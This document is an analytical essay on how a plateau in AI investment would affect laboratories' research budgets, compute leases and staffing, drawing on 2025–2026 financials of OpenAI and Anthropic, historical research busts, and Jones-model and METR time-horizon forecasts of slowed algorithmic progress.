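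The strongest evidence against scale as the main explanation is recent. In early 2026 Ho observed in the Epoch AI article that AI capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better training data explains this more easily than scale does. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, covered nothing after 2023 and left out the training that teaches models to reason. Forethought thinks reasoning training probably depends on scale too, because models below a certain ability succeed too rarely to learn from their successes, but it found no conclusive evidence.

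### Less credit for researchers, more for capital

If much of the measured progress came from scale, it can continue for years without any new discovery. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x.

This weakens the claim that growth in research staff drove progress. An r near 1 would then be too high. It also weakens Forethought's argument that the falling number of near-frontier experiments did no harm, because the discovery of new methods may well have slowed while the Transformer's growing advantage kept the measured rate of progress up.

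But the same finding implies that progress depends more on capital. Using figures from an earlier version of the work by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought found that since 2017 efficiency had doubled about every 7 months at the compute developers actually used, but about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. If that slower rate applied after a freeze in training compute, AI progress would continue at about a quarter of its former pace, not the 44 percent that follows from Todd's round numbers. Even a quarter may be too high, since nearly all the gain at constant compute came from the switch to the Transformer, and there is no guarantee of another invention of that size.

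A freeze could also make new inventions harder to find. A well-tuned older method can hide a new method's 3x saving in a small test, but a 100x saving in a larger test would be obvious. Forethought gives the example of a world that had never discovered the Transformer. With 2026 levels of compute, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM, so discovering it would take much less skill. Larger experiments therefore partly substitute for better researchers, and this benefit would stop growing when compute did.

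Forethought adds that this reasoning makes any forecast less certain in both directions. If each level of compute makes a new set of useful algorithms available, the record of earlier levels is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at the current one. Developers who had to stop at 10^27 FLOP might find that they had barely begun to explore what works at that scale.

If a lab with a flat budget moved compute from experiments to final training runs, it would gain more from the scale-dependent inventions it already had but have less compute to search for new ones.

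## Would a funding plateau cap research inputs as well as chip purchases?

A laboratory can keep paying for research after investors stop increasing their funding, as long as customers, savings or a parent company cover the cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ widely in their access to these other sources of money, so the same plateau would affect their research at different times.

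### Who pays now?

Until recently, outside investors paid for most of the research at both independent laboratories. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, so customers covered 38 percent of its costs. The figures come from audited accounts that leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and that the Financial Times verified. Anthropic's customers covered about the same share of its costs in the first half of 2025, and nearly all of them by the third quarter of 2026.

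| Company and period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Revenue as a share of costs | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | –$20.92 billion | 38 percent | Audited, leaked |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | –$13.5 billion | about 43 percent | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | –$2.1 billion | 36 percent | Published, unaudited |
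| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$0.97 billion | 109 percent | Published, unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | –$0.57 billion | 97 percent | Published, unaudited |

Anthropic's 2026 figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's third-quarter loss is a Financial Times figure, reported in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Anthropic's annual accounts for 2025 are also audited, as a prospectus requires, and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) gives that year's revenue as $4.59 billion. The net losses in the same accounts, $104 billion for nine months of 2026, mostly record the rising value of notes that investors could swap for shares, and took no money away from research.

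Two accounting details affect the comparison. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, note that Anthropic books the full price of what customers buy through cloud platforms, while OpenAI books only its own cut. This raises both Anthropic's revenue and its costs, which pushes its ratio towards 100 percent. But Anthropic's third-quarter costs also include the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

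OpenAI still needs investors. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays The Information's report that the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple to $105 billion. It originally expected to use $25 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware France's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The same article says OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September. But OpenAI has found new money harder to raise. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had secured about $15 billion.

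Anthropic has far more in reserve than it has ever spent. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that it had raised $141 billion by the middle of 2026 and still had $131 billion. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. In November, Anthropic and its founders sold more than $107 billion of shares to the public and a group of companies. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold about 23 million of those shares, so Anthropic received roughly $105 billion. Its reserves should now be close to $237 billion.

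Some of that money came from companies that sell to Anthropic. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC paid $26 billion in the private part of the sale, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All of them make or rent out AI hardware. If demand for AI fell, their sales would drop just when a laboratory most needed them to invest again.

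Alphabet and Meta pay for AI research out of advertising and other profits, and neither publishes what the research costs. Those profits no longer comfortably cover their data centres. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace. Meta sold $12.55 billion of bonds at 7.5 percent interest for a single data centre project in Texas. These companies could build fewer data centres without cutting research staff, so DeepMind's researchers are probably the safest of the three groups.

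### Borrowing against future revenue

Lenders now pay for a large part of the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt funding a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of that debt pays for TPUs, Google's AI chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.

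Broadcom, which helps make the chips, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of that debt, up to a reported $29 billion, if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest protected slice and wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion without protection. The unprotected lenders are also repaid last, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates. Google gives similar support for five data centres that other companies are building for Anthropic with $15.2 billion of debt.

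Epoch AI concludes from this that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in frontier compute. That looks right for the next year or two, and Anthropic's share sale since then strengthens the case. But the conclusion depends on laboratories' revenue continuing to grow, and it is not much help in predicting what lenders would do if that growth stopped. The debt also turns research spending into a fixed obligation, so a laboratory that rents its chips for five years must pay in year four even if it can no longer afford to.

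### If spending grows more slowly

OpenAI already plans for slower spending growth. Its revenue plus cash burn, a rough measure of total spending, comes to about $21 billion in 2025, $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Spending therefore grew 3.8x in 2026 and should grow 1.8x in 2027, according to the company's own projection, in which revenue triples.

If OpenAI's spending on staff and compute each grew 1.8x, its payroll could almost double in a year, about as fast as its staff has grown in the past. If each dollar also bought 30 percent more computing power, its compute would grow about 2.4x, compared with a little over 4x in 2025. Slower spending growth would therefore mostly slow compute, and might not affect hiring at all. Research inference could keep growing faster than either for a while, because it was recently a small part of the total, but each extra chip it used would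 be one fewer for experiments.

Anthropic has committed to most of its growth in compute for the next few years. Tom's Hardware calculated that its five largest contracts would cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers deliver. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on compute. Even without new contracts, its compute spending would grow to roughly 2.6 times that rate.

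### If spending stays flat

At Todd's rate of improvement in chips, a flat budget would buy 30 percent more compute every year. This holds for a laboratory that rents at current market prices, but one with long leases benefits only when they expire.

After a spending boom, most of a laboratory's compute leases are new. Suppose a laboratory tripled its compute spending each year until the plateau, and every lease runs for five years at a fixed rent. When the plateau begins, two-thirds of its compute budget goes on leases signed in the previous year. The table gives its compute as a multiple of the amount it had when spending stopped growing.

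| Years since spending stopped growing | Renting at current prices | On five-year leases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30x | 1.01x |
| 2 | 1.69x | 1.04x |
| 3 | 2.20x | 1.18x |
| 4 | 2.86x | 1.69x |
| 5 | 3.71x | 3.71x |

The laboratory that leases its chips gains almost nothing for three years. It catches up in the fifth year, when it can replace the chips it rented at the height of the boom. So a plateau would probably hurt research most in its first few years, even if the long-run improvement in chips never slowed.

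Actual laboratories fall between the two columns. Half of Anthropic's third-quarter compute spending went to short-term rentals at a premium. If the premium was 50 percent, moving all of that spending to ordinary contracts would give it a one-time gain of a fifth more compute for the same money. From early 2027, it can also cancel its largest Nvidia contract, with SpaceXAI, on 90 days' notice.

The 30 percent rate is a long-run average and a poor guide to any single year. Chip rents rose in early 2026, for example. But the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If laboratories stopped bidding against one another while chip production kept growing at close to that pace, rents would fall by much more than usual, and a laboratory without long leases would benefit greatly from the plateau.

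Wages tend not to fall, but staff cost too little for this to matter much. If researchers' pay takes up 10 percent of a flat research budget and rises 5 percent a year, it will take up about 13 percent after five years, leaving compute spending 3 percent lower. A laboratory with a flat budget could therefore keep all its researchers, though it could hardly triple their number each year. If it matched Anthropic's recent growth in staff, its payroll would rise from 10 percent of the budget to 73 percent in two years, even with pay unchanged.

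The amount of inference used for research would still grow, because models get cheaper to run. Anthropic told investors that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5, though Tom's Hardware notes that part of this saving came from a lower price rather than greater efficiency. If the whole saving applied inside the laboratory, a fixed amount of compute would complete about two-thirds more tasks.

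### How long could reserves hold spending up?

If outside investment plateaus, a laboratory with savings can postpone a plateau in its spending. Suppose Anthropic raised no more money after November 2026 and its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, about $68 billion a year. Its five largest contracts would cost $103 billion a year and everything else about $22 billion, leaving an annual gap of $57 billion. Its $237 billion in savings would cover that gap for about four years, or somewhat less with the smaller contracts that this estimate omits.

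Dropping the SpaceXAI contract, which costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, would reduce the gap to about $20 billion. Anthropic could then continue for more than a decade while spending about two-thirds more on compute than it does now. These figures are based on equal yearly payments, although the actual payments start low and rise. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic's research inputs could grow for several years after investors lost interest.

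OpenAI has much less room. It expects revenue of $13 billion in the fourth quarter, equivalent to $52 billion a year. If revenue stayed there while spending rose to the planned $145 billion, the company would use up $93 billion in 2027, most of the cash it held in September. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would hit $70 billion by the end of the year. Fourth-quarter revenue of $13 billion suggests little progress towards that target, although a surge in December could raise the annualised figure without adding much to the quarterly total.

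### If spending falls

If OpenAI stopped raising money and its revenue stopped growing, it would have to cut its spending to $52 billion a year once its savings ran out, 35 percent less than it spent in 2026.

A laboratory can't cut all its costs at the same speed. Of the $103 billion a year that Anthropic has committed under its largest contracts, it can cancel only the SpaceXAI portion, about 36 percent. A laboratory in a similar position might spend $15 million on staff and $85 million on compute, $55 million of which it can't cancel. If its budget fell by 20 percent, it could cut $20 million of flexible compute and keep all its staff. If its budget fell by 45 percent, it would have to cut all its flexible compute and dismiss all its staff to pay for the compute it can't cancel. Long before then, it would renegotiate with its suppliers or stop paying them.

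If a laboratory stopped paying for its chips, they would go to someone else. Broadcom, for instance, could take over Anthropic's lease or have the chips sold. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year, so rents that covered both costs could fall by almost 90 percent before running the chips lost money. Research inputs would then shrink at the laboratory that failed but might grow at rivals with cash, or at universities that could not afford such chips during the boom.

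The laboratories also use only part of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI thinks most of it probably doesn't go to frontier AI. In a slump, a surviving laboratory could expand by renting chips that other companies had bought for other purposes, even if nobody was buying new ones.

A general fall in AI investment would do less damage to the total stock of compute than to the companies that use it, because chips already installed keep working for several years. Research teams are easier to lose, since people who leave for other industries take what they know with them.

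### Ways to protect research

Cutting final training runs would free very little compute for other research. Final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that they were also a minority at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. At 10 percent, cancelling every final run would give the rest of research a one-time increase of 11 percent in compute, and would leave the laboratory with no new models to sell.

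Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026. Moving half of that to research would have given research about a fifth more compute. If the moved half had been earning as much revenue as the other half, the move would also have cost around $8 billion of revenue in six months, nearly as much as the whole compute bill for the period.

A laboratory short of cash would do better to shift compute from research to serving customers. Each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue, and it told investors that demand exceeded the compute it had. If it had shifted 5 percent of its compute from research to customers, and the extra customers had paid at the average rate, it would have earned about $3 billion more in half a year. Partner fees and marketing would have taken some of that, but the rest could have bought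 several times as much compute as research gave up. A laboratory might therefore protect its research in the long run by giving it less compute for a few months.

That depends on customers waiting. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, because revenue grew only about 1.5x in the third quarter after growing about 2.5x in the second. thezvi attributes the slowdown to seasonal effects and a run of models that were weak compared with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again. If he is right, sales respond fairly quickly to model quality, and a laboratory that cut research to please investors would soon lose customers.

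Labs could pay for research from revenue, as Anthropic more or less does already. You and Bye argue that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many businesses have yet to adopt them. That would help most in a slow plateau and less in a price war, and OpenAI has told investors that it may cut prices further.

Customers could also be a weaker source of money than they look. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can stop buying at any time. Anthropic didn't name the five, but if some are start-ups that pay for Claude with investors' money, a funding plateau would reduce Anthropic's revenue as well as its fundraising.

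When its research budget falls, a laboratory can keep all its researchers by cutting compute only slightly more than the overall budget. If researchers take 10 percent of the budget and it falls by 30 percent, keeping them all means cutting compute by 33 percent. In a cash crisis, keeping them costs even less, because stock awards, which use no cash, make up nearly two-thirds of personnel costs at Anthropic. Anthropic's cash payroll is probably around $600 million a quarter, some 6 percent of its compute bill. A laboratory would dismiss researchers to save money only if it were desperate or badly run, though it might well dismiss salespeople.

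### Pressure to cut anyway

Staff may leave if the shares they are paid in lose value. If a researcher receives two-thirds of her pay in shares and the shares lose half their value, her pay falls by a third without anyone deciding to cut it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm Truist of 32 of the biggest share offerings, which found that shares in more than half of the companies fell by at least 50 percent at some point in their first year. A laboratory could make up the loss by giving staff more shares, at the expense of its other shareholders.

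Employees who are already rich have another reason to leave. The Paypers expects Anthropic's listing to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Some will retire or start companies once they can sell their shares. But a slump would leave fewer rivals able to poach the rest, so researchers who want to keep working on large models might stay for lower pay.

Investors have little direct power over Anthropic. The company told them in its prospectus that a company owned by the seven founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and that a trust with no financial interest could appoint a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated public purpose against profit. Investors can't easily force such a company to cut research, but they can decline to buy more shares, and they came close to doing so in November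 2026. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, and after share prices fell sharply some were considering $1.1 trillion. Enough of them then bought at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion.

Research can lose resources even when a company's total budget isn't cut. OpenAI's president reportedly asked staff to favour projects that pay off within about six months. Under such an instruction, the company could keep the same number of researchers and chips but assign fewer of them to new training methods, and the change would not appear in its budget figures.

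Laboratories also have a strong reason to protect research inference in particular. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI systems improve their successors, and as a claim that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company that believes this would give up almost anything else before research inference.

### What happened to research in earlier busts

The internet boom of the 1990s is the best-studied case. In *Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), the economists James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen estimated how research spending at listed American high-tech companies responded to the cash they earned and the money they raised by issuing shares from 1990 to 2004, allowing for past research spending and sales. Research spending rose and fell with both sources of money at young companies, but didn't respond noticeably at mature ones. The economists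 concluded that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the 1990s research boom.

This evidence supports the second step of the argument, that investment paid for the growth in research, and suggests that a plateau would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than Google. An obvious weakness is that companies issue shares and hire researchers at the same time because both look promising. The economists used earlier values of the variables to reduce this problem, but no statistical method removes it entirely.

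Company-funded research also fell much less than share prices did. It rose from about 1.4 percent of American output in 1994 to about 1.9 percent in 2000, and was still around 1.7 percent in 2004. The Nasdaq share index lost nearly four-fifths of its value between 2000 and 2002.

Savings help to explain the difference. In *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (2011), Brown and Petersen estimated that young companies used their cash to reduce swings in research spending by about 75 percent during the 1998 to 2002 boom and bust in share issues. Research is costly to stop and restart, mainly because most of the money pays skilled people, who take the company's knowledge with them when they leave.

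Like those companies, today's laboratories hold a great deal of cash. Anthropic's reserves would cover more than three years of its total costs at the third-quarter rate, and OpenAI's would cover a little over one year at its 2026 rate. Unlike those companies, the laboratories now spend most of their research budgets on chips, which they can give up and rent again later without losing much knowledge. They therefore have less reason to smooth spending on compute than on staff, and the 75 percent figure probably applies better to researchers than to experiments.

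Telecommunications is a harsher precedent. Revenue at Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, fell from about $21 billion in the 2001 financial year to about $8.5 billion in 2003. Its research and development spending fell from about $3.5 billion to about $1.5 billion. Research and development took roughly a sixth of revenue in both years, so Lucent either didn't or couldn't protect it from the fall in revenue.

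Lucent lent money to the telephone companies that bought its equipment, and several of them failed. Broadcom and Google have taken on a similar risk by guaranteeing the debts behind Anthropic's chips and data centres, though Google at least has far larger profits to absorb a loss. The telephone companies also left behind a huge network of optical fibre, which later users got cheaply. An AI bust could likewise leave cheap chips for researchers, but they would have less time to use them, because AI chips are outdated within a few years while fibre lasts for decades.

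Lucent's research also followed its sales rather than its share price. If the same holds for Anthropic, its research depends mostly on whether businesses keep paying for Claude, and a fall in its share price would matter much less.

Artificial intelligence has also had funding busts, but they are weaker guides. After the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government in 1973, Britain stopped funding most of its university AI research. The American defence research agency, DARPA, also cut its support in the mid-1970s, ending a speech-recognition programme at Carnegie Mellon University worth about $3 million a year. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its AI spending again in the late 1980s.

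Research continued through both funding downturns. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997, before large-scale funding returned. AT&T, the telephone company that then owned Bell Labs, paid for the digit research out of its own revenue, while most academic researchers relied on university salaries and government grants. Both groups needed only ordinary computers, which became cheaper every year, and neither had long leases to pay.

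A lab today could not test ideas at the frontier on that kind of budget. Small-scale research would probably survive an AI bust, as it did then. The LSTM took more than a decade to become widely useful, largely because the computing power it needed was too expensive at first.

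## What happens to progress when research inputs stop growing?

When research effort stops growing, algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. In the Jones model, its path depends only on how fast efficiency was growing when the plateau began and on β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If efficiency had been growing 3x a year, five years of constant effort would raise it about 6.5x with β at 1 and about 14x with β at 0.5, compared with 243x if the old trend had continued.

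### Research effort held constant

In the Jones model, the growth rate of efficiency equals θ × R^λ × A^(−β). If research effort R stays constant, only A changes, and each 1 percent rise in efficiency lowers the growth rate by β percent. Efficiency itself rises at the rate g, so:

dg/dt = −β × g²

Let g0 be the growth rate when the plateau begins and t the number of years since then. The solution is:

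g(t) = g0 / (1 + β × g0 × t)

Adding up this growth over the years gives the level of efficiency:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + β × g0 × t)^(1/β)

Growth of 3x a year corresponds to a g0 of about 1.1 in natural logarithms. The table uses r = 1, close to the estimate for OpenAI, so λ and β are equal in each case.

| Years of constant effort | Old trend | Total gain, β = 1 | Gain in that year | Total gain, β = 0.5 | Gain in that year |
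|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 2.1x | 2.10x | 2.4x | 2.40x |
| 2 | 9x | 3.2x | 1.52x | 4.4x | 1.84x |
| 3 | 27x | 4.3x | 1.34x | 7.0x | 1.59x |
| 4 | 81x | 5.4x | 1.26x | 10.2x | 1.46x |
| 5 | 243x | 6.5x | 1.20x | 14.0x | 1.37x |

With β at 1, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, about 1.1 times its starting level, so its percentage growth slows. The toy laboratory that stopped hiring follows the same pattern in yearly steps. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern "fizzling out" and show that it occurs whenever a 1 percent rise in efficiency produces less than a 1 percent rise in new improvements, which in the Jones model means any β above zero.

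These figures weaken the hope that software progress could make up for a halt in compute growth. On Todd's round numbers, if training compute froze, effective compute would still grow at 44 percent of its former pace, because efficiency would keep tripling. If research effort froze at the same time, effective compute would grow at only 15 to 21 percent of its former pace over the first five years, and more slowly after that.

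### Why β matters as well as r

If λ and β are both 1 in one laboratory and both 0.5 in another, the two have the same r and can look identical during a boom, with research effort and efficiency tripling every year in both. Once effort stops growing, it no longer offsets the increasing difficulty of further progress, which slows the laboratory with the lower β much less.

Under constant effort, progress falls further behind its earlier pace over time. A laboratory with a β of 1 would need about 220 years to make the 243-fold gain that used to take five years. With a β of 0.5 it would need 27 years, and with a β of 0.3, 13 years.

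The starting rate of progress, which researchers dispute so much, turns out to matter less. Under steady growth, β × g0 equals λ times the growth rate of research effort, g_R. Substituting this into the formula for g(t) gives:

g(t)/g0 = 1 / (1 + λ × g_R × t)

The share of its old pace that a laboratory keeps once its research effort stops growing depends on λ and on how fast effort had been growing, not on whether efficiency had been growing 3x or 10x a year. For OpenAI, where g_R was about 1.15, efficiency growth after five years of constant effort would be 15 percent of its old rate if λ is 1, and 26 percent if λ is 0.5. A field whose effort had been growing only 10 percent a year would slow much less, keeping about two-thirds of its old pace even with λ at 1.

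A laboratory that starts with faster progress still gains more in absolute terms. If efficiency had been growing 10x a year and λ is 1, five years of constant effort would raise it about 46-fold, compared with 100,000-fold if the old trend had continued.

Nobody has measured λ and β separately for AI laboratories. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives only their ratio, for OpenAI. The chess estimate of β, 0.48, would imply a gain of about 15x over five years of constant effort. But chess programs are small and take little compute to test, so that estimate may not apply to language models.

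Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that β for AI lies between 0.3 and 1. Kwa wrote it for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and he describes his parameter values as educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. For a laboratory starting at 3x a year, that range gives between 6.5x and 26x over five years. Even the top of the range is about a tenth of what the old trend would give.

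The essay on the software intelligence explosion argues that the Jones model may fail when research inputs multiply within a few years, because Jones wrote it for an economy whose inputs and output grow a few percent a year. This objection carries less weight for a plateau, because a laboratory with constant staff and chips is closer to those conditions than one that triples in size every year.

### A flat budget that buys more chips

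Assuming constant research effort is more pessimistic than assuming constant spending, because improving chips let a flat budget buy more compute. Suppose a laboratory keeps its staff and compute budget flat, and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute every year. This is slightly higher than Todd's 30 percent, to allow for some fall in rental prices once laboratories stop outbidding one another. With a weight of 0.67 on compute, research effort grows at a log rate of 0.67 × ln(1.4), or about 0.225 a year. If r is 1, efficiency growth settles at the same rate, about 1.25x a year. Todd's 30 percent would give 1.19x.

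If efficiency had been growing 10x a year, and r were therefore about 2, the same flat budget would give 1.57x.

Progress takes years to slow to that rate. After five years, efficiency would still be growing about 1.36x a year if β is 1, and about 1.5x a year if β is 0.5. The table compares four paths for research effort over five years, again starting from 3x a year with an r of 1.

| What happens to research effort | Efficiency gain, β = 1 | Efficiency gain, β = 0.5 |
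|---|---|---|
| Halves at once, then stays constant | 3.7x | 8.7x |
| Stays constant | 6.5x | 14x |
| Grows 1.25x a year (flat budget, cheaper compute) | 11x | 22x |
| Keeps tripling | 243x | 243x |

A laboratory locked into five-year leases would start out close to the constant path and only later move up.

The flat-budget path is also a check on Todd's estimate that two years' progress might take five to seven if growth in both compute and the workforce slowed dramatically. Two years at his old pace would raise effective compute 144-fold. If training compute grows 1.4x a year and efficiency follows the flat-budget path, that rise takes 5.3 years with β at 0.5 and 6.4 years with β at 1. If the workforce keeps growing 2.3x a year while compute growth slows, it takes 4.5 to 5 years, at the upper end of his range of three to five for a slowdown in compute alone. The Jones model supports his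 figures, at least if he had a slowdown of about this size in mind.

A laboratory can keep falling behind its old trend after a temporary plateau ends. If research effort stays constant for three years and then starts tripling annually again, with β at 1, efficiency rises 4.3x during the plateau, which leaves the laboratory only about 1.7 years behind. Efficiency does not immediately return to growing 3x a year when growth in effort resumes, because the laboratory has already found many of the easier improvements. Two years later it is 2.7 years behind, and eventually it is the full three years behind. If funding recovered after a short slump, the laboratory would therefore return to its old growth rate but stay behind the old trend, unless its research effort grew faster than before.

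### A forecast of task length

Whitfill and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task. The horizon at a 50 percent success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Whitfill and colleagues' model has two equations. One makes the time horizon depend on effective compute, without fixing the form of the relationship in advance. The other is the Jones equation with experimental compute as the only input, so neither hiring people nor running AI researchers speeds up algorithmic progress in the model. This rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, and they say their forecast holds only until such an acceleration begins, if it ever does.

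They also make two simplifying assumptions about compute. Training compute and experimental compute grow in proportion, and the growth rate of efficiency adjusts immediately when compute slows. The result is:

growth of time horizon = s × (1 + r) × growth of research compute

Here research compute includes final training runs. The variable s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1 percent. If the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, s must have been constant. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

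The factor (1 + r) shows how much the link between money and research contributes to the slowdown. The 1 stands for larger training runs and the r for better algorithms. With r at 0.95, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by 26 percent if algorithmic progress continued at the same rate. Because algorithmic progress halves as well, the slowdown is 50 percent.

The history of compute is based on OpenAI, which has the most complete record. The spending figures come from OpenAI's tax filings and from Epoch AI. Converting those dollars into computing operations required guesses about which chips OpenAI used, how fully it used them and what it paid. The resulting line is roughly straight on a logarithmic scale from 2018 to 2025, and almost parallel to the line for time horizons.

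### The test on Llama and Qwen

Two parallel lines are weak evidence, since many things grew steadily over those years. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for models that differ in training compute but share the same algorithms. They chose two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and argue that within each family the developers changed little besides model size. If s is constant, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute when both are on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

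They estimated most models' time horizons from public benchmark scores. For Llama, they ran METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and they advise giving that measurement less weight. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation across 30 data points. The points levelled off somewhat at the top.

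One possible reason for the levelling is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the largest model. When Whitfill and colleagues used the formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla work to recalculate each model's compute as the minimum needed to reach the same prediction error, the share explained rose to 95 percent. They put s at about 0.45, so doubling training compute makes the time horizon about 37 percent longer.

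They don't consider the test decisive, because it rests on two families and still shows some sign of diminishing returns. A larger gap, and one that matters more for a funding plateau, is that the test measures the link between training compute and capability, not whether experimental compute sets the pace of algorithmic progress. The claim that it does rests on its plausibility, and the two conflicting estimates by Whitfill and Wu don't settle it.

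### Four years' delay, or seven

To forecast compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute would grow at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers extended the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the 2018–2025 rate.

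On these assumptions, AI agents would not reach a 50 percent success rate on tasks that take a person a month until 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. For an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at an 80 percent success rate because agents can complete only shorter tasks at that rate. A model that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task might succeed 80 percent of the time only on a twenty-minute task. More of the progress from there to month-long tasks then happens after compute growth has slowed. For the same reason, a slowdown delays long tasks more than short ones.

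Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which s falls as compute grows, as the levelling in their data suggests. This increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. They regard the main forecast as a lower limit on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing, and an upper limit if returns are increasing.

The assumption that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth biases their forecast in the opposite direction. It is reasonable while compute grows quickly, because the adjustment then takes months. When compute grows only 1.4x a year, the adjustment takes about two years to get halfway done even with λ at 1, and about five with the chess estimate of λ. If compute stopped growing, their formula would have algorithmic progress and the time horizon stop the same day, whereas the full Jones equation gives a further 6.5x to 14x of efficiency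 over five years. Their forecast is therefore too pessimistic about the first years of a severe slowdown, and more reliable for a mild one.

### If hiring continues

In their appendix on human researchers, Whitfill and colleagues roughly estimate that if compute growth halved but OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, the growth of the time horizon would fall by about 45 percent instead of 50.

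That calculation gives labour a weight of 0.67, citing the essay on the software intelligence explosion, but the essay assigns 0.67 to compute and 0.33 to labour. The error makes little difference. If OpenAI's compute had been growing 3.7x a year, the fall would be 43 percent with the printed weights and 47 percent with the corrected ones. Even with staff growing 2.3x a year, it would be 44 percent.

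Hiring does so little because training compute directly affects the time horizon, and because research still depends mostly on compute. In this model, a plateau that spared researchers' jobs but slowed chip purchases would therefore do almost as much damage as one that stopped both.

### The forecast a year later

Time horizons have since grown faster than the trend that the forecast started from. In late 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the recent doubling time at about four months instead of seven. In its first update of 2026, the group, which forecasts when AI will take over AI research, reported that AI coding agents had improved more than it expected over the previous three to five months and that METR's trend had continued at a rapid pace.

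Compute explains only part of this acceleration. A doubling every seven months is growth of 3.3x a year, close to the historical growth of OpenAI's compute. OpenAI's chips increased a little over fourfold in 2025, which by the proportional rule should have given a doubling about every six months. The observed doubling every four months is growth of 8x a year, so either algorithms improved faster than the rule predicts or laboratories changed how they used their compute.

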